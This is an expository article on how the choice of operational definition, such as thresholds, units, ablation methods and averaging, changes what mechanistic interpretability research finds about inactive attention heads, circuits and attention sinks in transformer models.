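# How the definition of a model component changes what interpretability research finds

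## Model components and the definitions used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal computations of neural networks produce behaviour. Much of the work consists of finding parts of a network. Researchers report, for example, that a language model contains some number of attention heads that do nothing, a set of neurons that respond to French, or a small circuit that carries out a grammatical task. These parts are not labelled in the model, so researchers have to identify them with a measuring procedure, which others could reasonably have set up differently.

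The number of attention heads identified as inactive in a language model depends on the test used. An attention head is a unit that moves information between words, and large models have hundreds or thousands of them. One common test flags a head as inactive if it gives a large share of its attention to the first token of the text, which usually carries little meaning. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this test with eleven others across 14 models. They measured how many flagged heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, within 1% of the original. On average, they could switch off 4.6% of heads using the first-token test and 12.2% using the best of the other eleven tests for each model.

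Both figures answer the same question when it is put in ordinary words. The construct is the property the researcher wants to talk about, in this case that a head does no useful work. The operational definition is the full procedure for deciding, yes or no, whether each head has that property. Construct validity, a term from psychology, refers to whether the procedure captures the construct.

### Parts of a transformer

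Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of them reads from the stream and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ, leaving out normalisation steps, as

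h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. The final vector is therefore a sum: the original token vector plus everything that every component wrote along the way. This is why it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed.

An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over the tokens available to it, and the weights sum to one. It also computes a value vector for each token. Its output is the weighted average of those vectors, which an output matrix then maps into the residual stream. Researchers can measure a head's weights, value vectors or output, and may reach different conclusions from each. For example, if a head puts nearly all its weight on the first token, the size of its output depends mainly on the size of that token's value vector,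 and a vector close to zero produces almost no output.

The MLP processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back. A neuron is one entry of that hidden layer. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have looked for other units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation vector h as Dz, where D has many more columns than h has dimensions and only a few entries of z are nonzero. Each column of D, together with its strength in z, is a feature. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. Its nodes may be heads, whole MLP blocks, neurons or features.

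The architecture fixes some of these units. Head 7 in layer 12 has its own weights and is the same head for anyone who downloads the model. Researchers call a head a "retrieval head" if it scores high enough on some test, so head 7 in layer 12 may qualify under one rule but not another. SAE features fall in between, because each has a fixed position within one trained autoencoder, but a second autoencoder trained on the same activations may have no matching feature.

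A component can have a definite location in a network without being a natural part of it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, since both neurons and heads respond to several kinds of thing. They also distinguish two directions of research. In one, researchers take the network apart and study what each part does, while in the other they start from a concept or role and look for parts that match. Labels like "retrieval head" typically come from the second direction, which requires care because any score will produce a top-ranked head, whether or not that head fits the role.

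### Six choices in an operational definition

An operational definition involves choices of unit, score, inputs, threshold and aggregation, and usually also an intervention to check the result. For the first-token test of inactive heads they come out like this:

| Choice | What the researcher decides | The first-token test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What kind of part can receive the label | One attention head |
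| Score | Which quantity stands in for the property | Attention weight on the first token |
| Inputs and token positions | Which texts to use, and where in them to read the score | All positions in MMLU questions |
| Threshold | How high or low a score earns the label | A cut-off on the average weight, varied to flag more or fewer heads |
| Aggregation | How many readings become one figure | Average over positions within an input; share of flagged heads averaged over inputs |
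| Intervention | Which change to the model tests the label | Set the flagged heads' outputs to zero and measure accuracy again |

The choice of unit can reverse a finding. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once with heads and MLP blocks as units and once with individual neurons. With heads and blocks, a median of 88.6% of the parts in an example's circuit, by one scoring method, recurred in at least half of the task's examples. With neurons, the median was 3.9%. But the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons hurt the task far more than removing another task's, whereas removing its own circuit of heads and blocks hurt it about as much as removing another task's circuit.

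A threshold can be a fixed cut-off or a rank cut-off. With a fixed cut-off, such as "average weight above 0.3", the number of labelled heads can vary between models. A rank cut-off, such as "the top 10%", sets that number in advance, so a paper that uses one can report which heads it found, but the number of heads is not a finding. Combining results across examples often involves a second, less visible threshold. To identify a task's components from circuits for single examples, Li and Subramani kept those that appeared in at least a given share of the circuits. Raising that share from 85% to 100% cut the average reuse of heads and blocks from 60.8% to 38.5%.

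The usual intervention is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input.

Zero ablation is the easiest to run, but zero has no special meaning for most activations and can push the model far from the states it normally occupies, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal and remove only the information that varies across the chosen dataset, so the dataset becomes part of the definition. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of prompts that concern either Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Swapping activations between these prompts can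 reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect only that the subject is a political leader. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements. The two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network, and the average activation may be a vector that no real input produces. The choice of ablation method does not always change the conclusions. Li and Subramani reached the same ones when they repeated their main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

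Where the replacement happens in the computation also matters. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The code zeroed a slice of the attention module's output, but by that point the output matrix has mixed all twelve heads together, so the slice doesn't correspond to any one head. Huang compared this with zeroing the head's output before the matrix, on a task where the model sees four words followed by the first three again and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects under the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Zeroing the slice after the matrix is a mistake, not a reasonable alternative, but a paper could describe either method as "we zeroed the head".

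### Five kinds of conclusion that a definition can change

Changing the definition of a component can change how many components researchers find, which ones they find, where in the network those components are, how two models compare, and what the components do. A finding may hold in one of these respects and fail in another, so it helps to consider each separately.

The number of components found can change by orders of magnitude depending on how the total they must account for is defined. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how many components it takes to account for 90% of a model's prediction. Some components push towards the predicted token and others push against it, and in the model studied the opposing contributions added up to twenty times the net at the median. If the net is 1, the supporting contributions add up to 21 and the opposing ones to 20. A few large contributions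 are enough to reach 0.9, which is 90% of the net, but 90% of the support is 18.9. The count was tens of components when the total was the net, and tens of thousands, about half of all the components in the model, when absolute values were used. The count also depended on the choice of inputs, because confident predictions relied on fewer components.

Two methods can find different components even when they return sets of similar size. Li and Subramani scored components in two ways, both based on how activations change between a prompt and an altered version of it. One method multiplies the change by a gradient, and the other uses a relevance signal passed backwards through the network. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than the gradient method's circuits for two different tasks. Definitions also affect which heads count as similar. *Which Question Is Your Attention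 Metric Answering?* (2026) simulated groups of three heads and measured which of two was closer to the third. It compared two conventions for treating the attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention despite having little relevant content. The conventions gave different answers in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the distance measure and the size of the sink, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

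Where a component appears in a model can depend on the criteria used to find it. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) dates the onset of a sink to the first layer at which a score crosses a threshold, and calls this an operational definition. Its main result, that onset can be localised to within about two to three layers, held when the score had to stay above the threshold for two or three consecutive layers. In GLM-Z1, one of the models studied, every prompt examined had several separate sink episodes, so "the layer where the sink forms" is less meaningful there than in a model whose score crosses the threshold once and stays above it. Results were much less stable in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which varied the settings of circuit discovery for one task in GPT-2 small. The behaviour was located mainly in early layers in 47.9% of the resulting circuits and mainly in late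 layers in 43.6%.

The choice of definition can also reverse a comparison between models. Using the first-token test, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 8.3% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B but only 2.1% in a preference-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B. Using the best of the other scores, they could remove 8.1% in Llama and 20.6% in OLMo. However, the best score was chosen separately for each model, so the second comparison does not quite use a single definition.

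Claims about what components do are the hardest to support. Removing the five heads that Huang's corrected method picked out lowered the log-probability of the right answer on the copying task by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random sets of five. This shows that the heads matter for the task but not that they are copying heads, because removing them might disrupt the model in general. When Huang compared the damage on copying with the damage on arithmetic, the difference was only suggestive (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger run (p = 0.274). *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) likewise holds that a component's semantic role can't be established just by showing that the component is important to a behaviour and carries readable information about it.

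### Measuring overlap

To compare the sets that two definitions pick out, researchers mostly use Jaccard overlap, also called IoU. It is the number of items the sets share divided by the number of items in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It tends to be lower than one might expect. The highest overlap between any two of the twelve inactive-head scores was 0.58, with each score flagging about 10% of heads. Two sets of 100 heads with that overlap would share about 73. Unequal sizes also lower the overlap, so a set of 50 entirely inside a set of 500 has an overlap of only 0.1.

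Two sets of k items drawn at random from a pool of N will share some items by chance. Each item in the first set has a k/N chance of being in the second, so on average the sets share k²/N items and together contain 2k − k²/N distinct items. Dividing the first number by the second gives a chance overlap of about k/(2N − k). Two random sets of 100 heads from 1,000 share about 10 of the 190 heads in either set, an overlap of about 0.05. With sets of 500, the chance overlap rises to 0.33. The same reported overlap can therefore be well above chance for small sets but not for large ones.

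The formula also helps interpret Huang's result. Two random sets of five heads out of 144 would share none about 84% of the time, so the disjoint lists are what two unrelated rankings would usually produce. When there are many more components to choose from, beating chance can be too weak a test. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in the graph that Mahale used, and two random circuits of 200 connections would have an expected overlap of about 0.003, so real circuits can overlap many times more than that and still share very few connections.

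A uniform random draw may also be the wrong comparison. In Li and Subramani's data, one scoring method produced circuits made mostly of MLP blocks, whatever the task. Its circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, more than the 0.23 overlap between the two scoring methods' circuits for the same task. So for their ablation tests, Li and Subramani drew random sets with the same mix of component types. Huang drew some of the controls from the same layers as the selected heads.

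### Specifications and multiverse analysis

A specification is one complete combination of analysis choices. Three options for each of the six choices above would give 3⁶ = 729 specifications, and most papers report one. Steegen et al. (2016), writing about psychology, proposed running the analysis under every reasonable specification and reporting all the results, which they called a multiverse analysis. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious* that options that are defensible individually can be indefensible together, so whether a specification is reasonable has to be judged for the whole combination.

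## Attention sinks and the choice of threshold

In language models, the attention sink is usually the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common explanation. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and much of it goes to a few tokens with little relevant content. Counting sinks requires a threshold for the share of attention a token must receive, and the choice of threshold can change both the number of sinks and which tokens qualify.

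### Average attention to the first token

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, reduced the phenomenon to one percentage per model. For each head, they take a text of T tokens, read the weight A_i that each position i gives to the first token, and average over positions:

α = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T) / T

A head has a sink if α exceeds a cut-off, set at 0.3. A model's score is the percentage of heads, across all its layers, that have a sink. T is fixed, typically at 64, to keep comparisons fair. By this measure, 99.0% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink on the first token, compared with 97.5% in Mistral-7B and 77.0% in GPT2-XL. The first-token test for inactive heads uses nearly the same average, but a high α means only that the head has a sink and doesn't establish whether the head is inactive.

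Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and makes the percentage less sensitive to text length than higher thresholds do. This doesn't show that a head at 0.31 differs in kind from one at 0.29. For some comparisons, the exact threshold hardly matters. Across 17 kinds of text, including legal documents, source code and emails, the percentages were similar at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 and fluctuated slightly at 0.4.

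Text length has a larger effect. The percentage tends to fall as texts get longer, and it falls faster when the cut-off is stricter. Part of this is arithmetic. In these models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token always gives itself a weight of 1. If a head has no preference at all, the second position gives the first token 1/2, the third gives it 1/3, and so on:

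α = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

A head with no preference among tokens gives the first token an average weight of 0.31 on a nine-token text, 0.29 on ten tokens and 0.07 on 64. It passes the 0.3 cut-off on any text of up to nine tokens, a cut-off of 0.2 on up to 17, and a cut-off of 0.4 on up to six. On a three-token text every head passes at 0.3, even if the later tokens give the first token no weight, because the first token's weight on itself already brings the average to at least 1/3.

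At 64 tokens, the cut-off of 0.3 is about four times the no-preference value, so this arithmetic cannot explain the 99% for LLaMA3-8B. At 1,000 tokens, it is about forty times the no-preference value. The cut-off is therefore harder to reach on longer texts, and percentages measured at different lengths are not comparable even if both papers used the same cut-off. Subtracting the no-preference value would correct for the arithmetic, but not for any real tendency of heads to spread their attention more widely in longer texts.

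### Sinks away from the first token

When Gu and colleagues gave the models a single repeated token, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 99.0% to 0% in LLaMA3-8B, and also fell to 0% in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. On random sequences of different tokens, the share in LLaMA3-8B was still 91.2%, so the text's lack of meaning does not explain the drop.

The explanation lies in how these models represent position. A head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the attending position with a key vector from each token it can attend to. LLaMA and Mistral models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and add nothing to the token vectors themselves. Identical tokens therefore enter the first layer as identical vectors, and each head computes the same value vector for all of them. However the head distributes its weights, a weighted average of identical vectors is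 that same vector, so every position leaves the layer unchanged relative to the others. The same argument applies to the next layer and to every layer after it. Whatever normally sets the first token apart inside the model is now present in every copy, and no copy can hold most of the attention. Gu and colleagues prove that in a model with no position encoding each of t copies receives exactly 1/t. With rotated queries and keys, the most that any copy can receive is

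e^(2ξ) / (e^(2ξ) + t − 1)

where ξ is the product of the lengths of the query and key vectors. As long as ξ stays bounded, this limit goes to zero as t grows.

GPT2-XL was the exception, with 62.3% of heads still passing the threshold on repeated tokens. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors, so the repeated tokens already differ when they enter the first layer. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5, the share of heads with a sink on the first token dropped to 1.4%, and 57.6% had one on the fifth.

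The 0% in LLaMA3-8B is correct for the first token, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the internal state behind sinks has gone, when it has spread to every position. Training can also move a sink elsewhere without dispersing it, and a measurement of only the first token would miss it. Gu and colleagues trained small models in which the second token of every training sequence was always the same. In these models, 69.0% of heads had a sink on the second token and none had one on the first. In another version, they gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. About 73% of heads then had a sink on the extra key, and again none had one on the first token.

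In image generators, the first position can be a poor stand-in for the attention sink. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which produces an image by removing noise over many steps. Its image and text tokens form one sequence in which every token can attend to every other. For each head and step, Wu and Summa averaged the attention that each token receives from all positions and labelled the top k tokens as sinks. They report in the main text that the first position was the top sink in less than 0.1% of cases, but in their layer-by-layer results they give less than 0.2% for two of the three layers. Of 48,000 sinks they recorded, 47,999 were text tokens, which are near the end of the sequence. They note that averaging over positions favours text tokens in this model because most of the attending positions are image tokens.

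A top-k rule selects the k tokens that receive the most attention, so it finds k sinks in every head, even one that spreads its attention evenly. In the layer with the strongest concentration, the top token received about 9.5% of attention on average, compared with 1.9% in an earlier layer. The average head in either layer would fall far below a cut-off of 0.3, or 30%.

The value of k also affects whether the sinks seem to matter. Blocking attention to the top sink in one layer had no significant effect on an automatic measure of how well images match their prompts, or on the score from HPS-v2, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. Blocking the top five lowered the preference score slightly, by 0.002. Wu and Summa also found that blocking sinks lowered the preference score by 0.005 more than blocking the same number of random tokens at k = 10, and by 0.020 more at k = 50,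 while the match to the prompt stayed stable throughout. It is therefore fair to call sinks unnecessary at k = 1, but at k = 50 this is fair only if the sole concern is whether the image fits the prompt.

### Rival definitions of a sink token

Other rules use a multiple of the average instead of a fixed share. Su and colleagues' formula adds up all the attention a token receives and compares the total with the mean total over tokens, using a large multiple such as 1,000 as the cut-off. The attention from each position sums to 1, so the L tokens in a text receive L units in total, and the mean is always 1. No token can receive more than L, so the 1,000-times rule cannot identify a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. This includes the 64-token texts on which nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B has a sink by the fixed-share rule.

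A stricter rule could require a token to receive more than 90% of a head's attention on average, or require every position to give it at least 1 − ε for some small ε. If a third of positions give the first token all their attention and the rest give it none, the head passes the 0.3 cut-off but fails the every-position rule.

Such rules can diverge widely. If a head gives the first token 35% of its attention on average and spreads the rest evenly, the total attention that token receives is 22 times the mean per token in a text of 64 tokens, 700 times in one of 2,000 and 3,500 times in one of 10,000.

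| Rule | 64 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention above 0.3 | Sink | Sink | Sink |
| Token with the most attention | Sink | Sink | Sink |
| Total above 100 times the mean | No | Sink | Sink |
| Total above 1,000 times the mean | No | No | Sink |
| Average attention above 0.9 | No | No | No |
| At least 0.9 from every position | No | No | No |

None of these rules depends on what the token contains. Su and colleagues insist that a sink must be uninformative as well as highly attended, but their formula measures only attention. The omission makes little difference for a marker at the start of a text. It makes a large difference in vision-language models, which process images as sequences of tokens, because a few of those tokens may receive high attention for being informative.

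In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times a uniform share of the attention going to the image and lay outside a box around the object that the question asked about. Without the second condition, the rule would have wrongly counted many of the object's own tokens as sinks. In the upper half of the layers, about 85% of the tokens above the attention cut-off were inside the box in two of the ten models, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-2B, compared with 5% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

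A multiple of the uniform share also changes its meaning with the size of the image. One hundred times uniform is 38% of the image's attention when the image has 261 tokens, 9% when it has 1,080 and 0.8% when it has 12,400, so Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing sink counts across image sizes. They also classified a model as sink-bearing if its sinks held more than 15% of the image's attention in the layer where they were strongest. Qwen3-VL-2B's sinks held 12% on one dataset, but 17% and 20% on two others with larger images. This may be partly because a token in a larger image needs a smaller share of attention to count as a sink, and because the larger-image datasets had no boxes marking the relevant object, so it could not be excluded. But the sinks were also stronger on those datasets, at over 1,000 times uniform compared with 163, so the change in classification is probably not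 just an artefact of how sinks were identified.

### Moving the cut-off in an audio-visual model

Some researchers identify sinks by looking for extreme values in a token's hidden state (its vector in the residual stream) rather than by measuring attention. They do this because such values often accompany sinks, although the two are separate phenomena. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) compares two rules of this type on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text together.

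Under one rule, from work on language models, a token is a sink if the largest entry in its hidden state, ignoring sign, is above 100 and also above 1,000 times the median entry in that layer. The other rule, from work on vision-language models, uses only a few dimensions already known to take extreme values at sinks. A token is a sink if its entry there is at least 20 times the root mean square of its whole vector.

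The language-model rule typically found one sink per layer. The vision-language rule labelled more and more tokens as sinks in deeper layers, eventually most of them. When the question was whether a helicopter was visible, the labelled tokens included the ones showing the helicopter. The dimensions that the rule relies on were large for most tokens in this model, so a high value did not distinguish sinks from other tokens.

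A natural response is to raise the cut-off. Yoo and colleagues tried this on two sizes of the model and four benchmarks, and measured what percentage of input tokens the rule labelled:

| Cut-off | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0–15.3% | 24.5–33.3% |
| 25 | 1.3–2.5% | 11.4–16.4% |
| 30 | 0.03–0.13% | 6.0–8.3% |

At a threshold of 30, the rule labels very few tokens as sinks in the 3B model, but at least 600 in every 10,000 in the 7B model. A researcher who tuned the threshold on the smaller model and then applied it to the larger one would conclude that the larger one had around a hundred times as many sinks.

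The number of dimensions may explain part of the difference. An entry that is τ times the root mean square of a vector with D entries accounts for τ²/D of the vector's squared length. With the 3,584 dimensions in Yoo and colleagues' main analysis, an entry must account for at least 25% of the squared length to reach a cut-off of 30. With 2,048 dimensions, it must account for at least 44%. Smaller models usually have fewer dimensions, so the same cut-off is stricter for them.

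Even a well-chosen cut-off would not make the two rules agree, because they rank tokens differently. Yoo and colleagues developed a method for improving accuracy that turns the outputs of attention heads towards the value vectors of sink tokens. When they chose sinks with the language-model rule, accuracy rose in six of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by less than one point each time. Accuracy fell in all eight when they used only the highest-scoring token from the vision-language rule, and the 3B model dropped from 55.0% to 44.0% on one benchmark. Keeping one token is the strictest possible threshold, so these losses come from how the rule scores tokens.

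They also set the extreme dimensions to zero at selected tokens. Accuracy on a hallucination benchmark fell from 71.6% to zero when they did this at the one token identified by the language-model rule, but only to 71.1% when they did it at all the other tokens that the vision-language rule had labelled. The model clearly depends on that one token. However, zero accuracy is worse than guessing, which suggests that the edit stopped the model from giving usable answers at all, and replacing such extreme values with zero is a drastic change. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two rules pick out different things than of what the sink normally contributes.

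### When the exact threshold does not matter

In some models, the cut-off can change a lot with little effect. Zhang and colleagues counted sinks by attention, but they also looked for a property that would explain why an image token becomes a sink. They compared each image token's key with the key of the text-sink, the text token that receives the most attention, using cosine similarity after subtracting the average image key. The similarity is 1 when two keys point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

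In the four sink-bearing models that let every token attend to all earlier ones, sinks had a median similarity between 0.95 and 1.00, while other image tokens stayed near zero. Few tokens fell in between, so almost any cut-off in the gap separates the same two groups. Zhang and colleagues used the score to choose which keys to edit, shifting each selected key along the text-sink's direction until it matched the median image key. In the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models, any cut-off from 0.4 to 0.9 caught every sink, and they report that it gave the same edit. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, the number of selected tokens rose toward the lower end of that range, from about seven per image at 0.5 to 17 at 0.4, and it reached 84 at 0.3.

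Of the seven tokens selected at 0.5, only four met the 100-times attention rule. The other three received between 10 and 100 times a uniform share, and their keys matched the text-sink's just as closely. Zhang and colleagues regard them as sinks that the attention cut-off arbitrarily excluded. Their interventions support this reading by showing that the key's direction produces the attention. When they gave eight random image tokens the text-sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the image's attention. In the three models built on Qwen3, removing the shared direction from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share to zero, while removing a random direction barely changed it.

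The wide band of thresholds does not apply to every model. Pixtral-12B has a single strong sink, but thresholds in the band select about ten tokens around it. Only a threshold above 0.8 isolates the sink, though editing the extra tokens did no apparent harm.

Gemma-4 is a more serious exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens, and the text-sink is too far back for the question to attend to it. A few image tokens receive 63% to 81% of the image's attention in these layers. Their keys resemble the text-sink's less closely, with median similarities of 0.56 to 0.87, and other tokens score higher. At every cut-off, fewer than half of the tokens selected by key score were sinks by the attention rule, and cut-offs above 0.7 also excluded some sinks. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window,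 attention on the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds and much of the question's attention returned to the text. The image tokens seem to have served as substitutes for the text-sink when it was out of range.

The sinks in Gemma-4 also contribute more to the attention output than those in the other models. In the four models with full attention, sinks held 29% to 77% of the image's attention but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output, because their value vectors were small. In Gemma-4, the value vectors were of ordinary size and the sinks supplied most of the output. Editing the sinks' keys changed predictions far more in Gemma-4 than in the other models, although the size of the effect depended on the images. For Gemma-4-12B, the divergence between the original and edited predictions was 0.531 on one dataset and 0.002 on another. Zhang and colleagues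 did not trace the cause of this difference.

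## Averaging over layers, heads and prompts

A threshold determines whether one head has a sink on one text. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, and researchers may run it on thousands of texts, so they have to combine many results to describe the whole model. They usually report a single percentage, which can be the same for models with very different sinks.

Suppose a model has ten layers. It scores 30% if 30% of the heads in every layer have a sink, but also if every head in three layers has one and no head in the other seven does. The average therefore doesn't show whether sinks depend on depth. Real models can be closer to the second case. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, plotted the share of sink heads layer by layer in six models and found that it surged to nearly 100% at a certain depth.

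### Averaging before or after the threshold

A head might give the first token 0.6 of its attention on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest. Its average would be 0.35, so a researcher who averages first and then applies the usual cut-off of 0.3 would count one sink head. A researcher who applies the cut-off to each prompt would find a sink on half of them and count half a head. If the head gave 0.6 on only a third of the prompts, its average would be 0.27, and averaging first would count no sink heads.

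Some attention heads act as sinks on one kind of text but not on another. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, reproduces an example that Guo and colleagues (2024) found in Llama 2-7B. The head's attention concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text but is varied on computer code from GitHub. If such a head scored 0.6 on prose and 0.1 on code, and the threshold for a sink head were 0.3, averaging the scores before applying the threshold would make it a sink head whenever prose made up more than 40% of the test set. The label would then depend on the mix of texts as much as on the head.

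Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, apply the threshold before averaging. They compute the percentage of heads with a sink on each text, then average the percentages across texts. A head that is a sink on half the texts therefore counts as half, but the final figure doesn't show how the sinks are distributed across heads. Two heads that are each sinks on half the texts give the same result as one that always is and one that never is. Sun and colleagues also count a sink at any position in the first half of the text, so their percentage is at least as high as the first-token percentage for the same readings.

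### The layer where a sink begins

To find out what causes a sink, researchers often look for the layer where it starts. Here is an invented model in which the common definitions disagree:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 5% | 30% | 52% | 45% | 55% | 60% | 95% | 95% |

The first layer where at least half the heads have a sink is layer 3. Requiring two or three consecutive layers above 50% moves the onset to layer 5, and the largest jump between adjacent layers is at layer 7. Using the first layer to cross the threshold can pick up a brief fluctuation, which requiring consecutive layers avoids. Using the largest jump needs no threshold, but it selects a layer even when the score rises gradually.

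*Before Attention Sinks Form*, from October 2026, tests whether a model's hidden states change before a sink appears, and compares the results for first crossing with those for the two- and three-consecutive-layer rules. It summarises how the variation among a prompt's token vectors is spread over different directions, then tests whether these summaries help to predict a sink beyond what current attention already reveals. It compares prompts only at the same layer of the same model, so a predictor could not succeed by using layer depth alone. The table gives the gain in average precision, which measures how well the predictor ranks prompts that are about to form a sink above the others, with 1 as a perfect score.

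| Sink forms within | Gain, first crossing | Gain, two consecutive layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | +0.107 | +0.217 |
| 3 layers | +0.053 | +0.079 |
| 4 layers | −0.021 | +0.045 |

Under both definitions, the confidence intervals exclude zero for predictions two and three layers ahead and include it for four. Requiring three consecutive layers changed the size of the gain but still placed the signal two to three layers ahead. On 500 further prompts for Qwen3, the summaries improved prediction of a sink exactly two layers ahead by 0.232. Without 128 prompts that an earlier analysis had already used, the gain was 0.102, and its confidence interval included zero.

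The onset layer is stable in some models. Across 24 combinations of cut-offs and token positions, the median onset layer was always 4 in Qwen2.5 and always 7 in Qwen3, but it ranged from 5 to 8 in GLM-4 and from 6 to 11 in GLM-Z1. Even a stable median can hide differences between prompts. In the main Qwen3 sample, 10 prompts formed a sink at layer 3 and 40 at layer 7. The mean is 6.2, close to a layer where no prompt formed a sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the depth at which sinks emerge is fixed for each model, for example layer 5 in Pythia-410M, but this is evidently not true of every model.

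Some models have no single layer where attention sinks begin. Besides GLM-Z1, whose sinks come in several episodes, *Before Attention Sinks Form* describes Qwen3.6-27B, which uses full attention only in every fourth layer. On 50 prompts of 256 tokens, 11 prompts met the sink criterion at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. Of the 27 prompts that met it at any layer, only 5 still did at the next full-attention layer. The layer where prompts first met the criterion also depended on the measurement. It was usually layer 15 on 64-token prompts, but when the average left out the first 64 positions of the longer prompts, none met the criterion before layer 47. In every setting, sinks appeared and disappeared across layers.

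The consecutive-layer rule can fail for a different reason in GPT-OSS-20B, which alternates full-attention layers with windowed layers like those in Gemma-4. On texts long enough for the first token to fall outside the window, two neighbouring layers could never both qualify, so the rule would detect no sink even if the full-attention layers had a strong one.

### Secondary sinks

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found attention sinks that exist in only some of a network's layers. They fed long solutions to maths problems into 11 model families. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved like ordinary tokens until layer 22, where the MLP turned their hidden states towards the first token's and they began to attract attention. Such secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers, the longest for about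 half the network. They received less attention than the first token and were mostly tokens with little meaning.

The first token's score falls towards the middle of the network and recovers later. Secondary sinks start where the score is lowest, and Wong and colleagues suggest that they make up for the dip. The evidence is that the dip and the secondary sinks occur at the same depth, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

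A whole-model average would hide most of this. In a network of 48 layers, a token that received 0.4 of the attention in 2 layers and none in the others would average 0.02. If it received 0.4 in 22 layers, it would average 0.18, still well below 0.3. A score for the first token alone would show the dip but not the tokens that attract attention during it.

Averaging over positions also understates attention to tokens late in a text, because earlier tokens cannot attend to them. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a token with 9,530 others before it can receive attention from only 470 positions. Even if all 470 gave it their full attention, its average over the whole text would be only 0.047. Wong and colleagues avoid this by dividing the total attention a token receives by the number of positions that can attend to it. Tests commonly use 64-token texts, which would end long before the first secondary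 sink in their example.

Their counts also depend on a definition. They found the first examples by attention, then switched to a quicker rule that counts a token as a sink if its hidden state has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the first token in the same layer. This rule would miss any sink whose hidden state did not resemble the first token's. Using it, they grouped sinks by starting layer and lifetime and found three groups in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B. Secondary sinks were weak or absent in small base models and became more prominent after extra training on mathematics, as in Qwen2-Math-7B compared with Qwen2-7B. CodeLlama had no secondary sinks.

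### What the necessity theorem proves

Ran-Milo's theorem that sinks are necessary is compatible with sinks being rare in a model. For networks of several layers, the theorem requires a sink only at some layer and some position, while a sink percentage is an average over all layers and positions.

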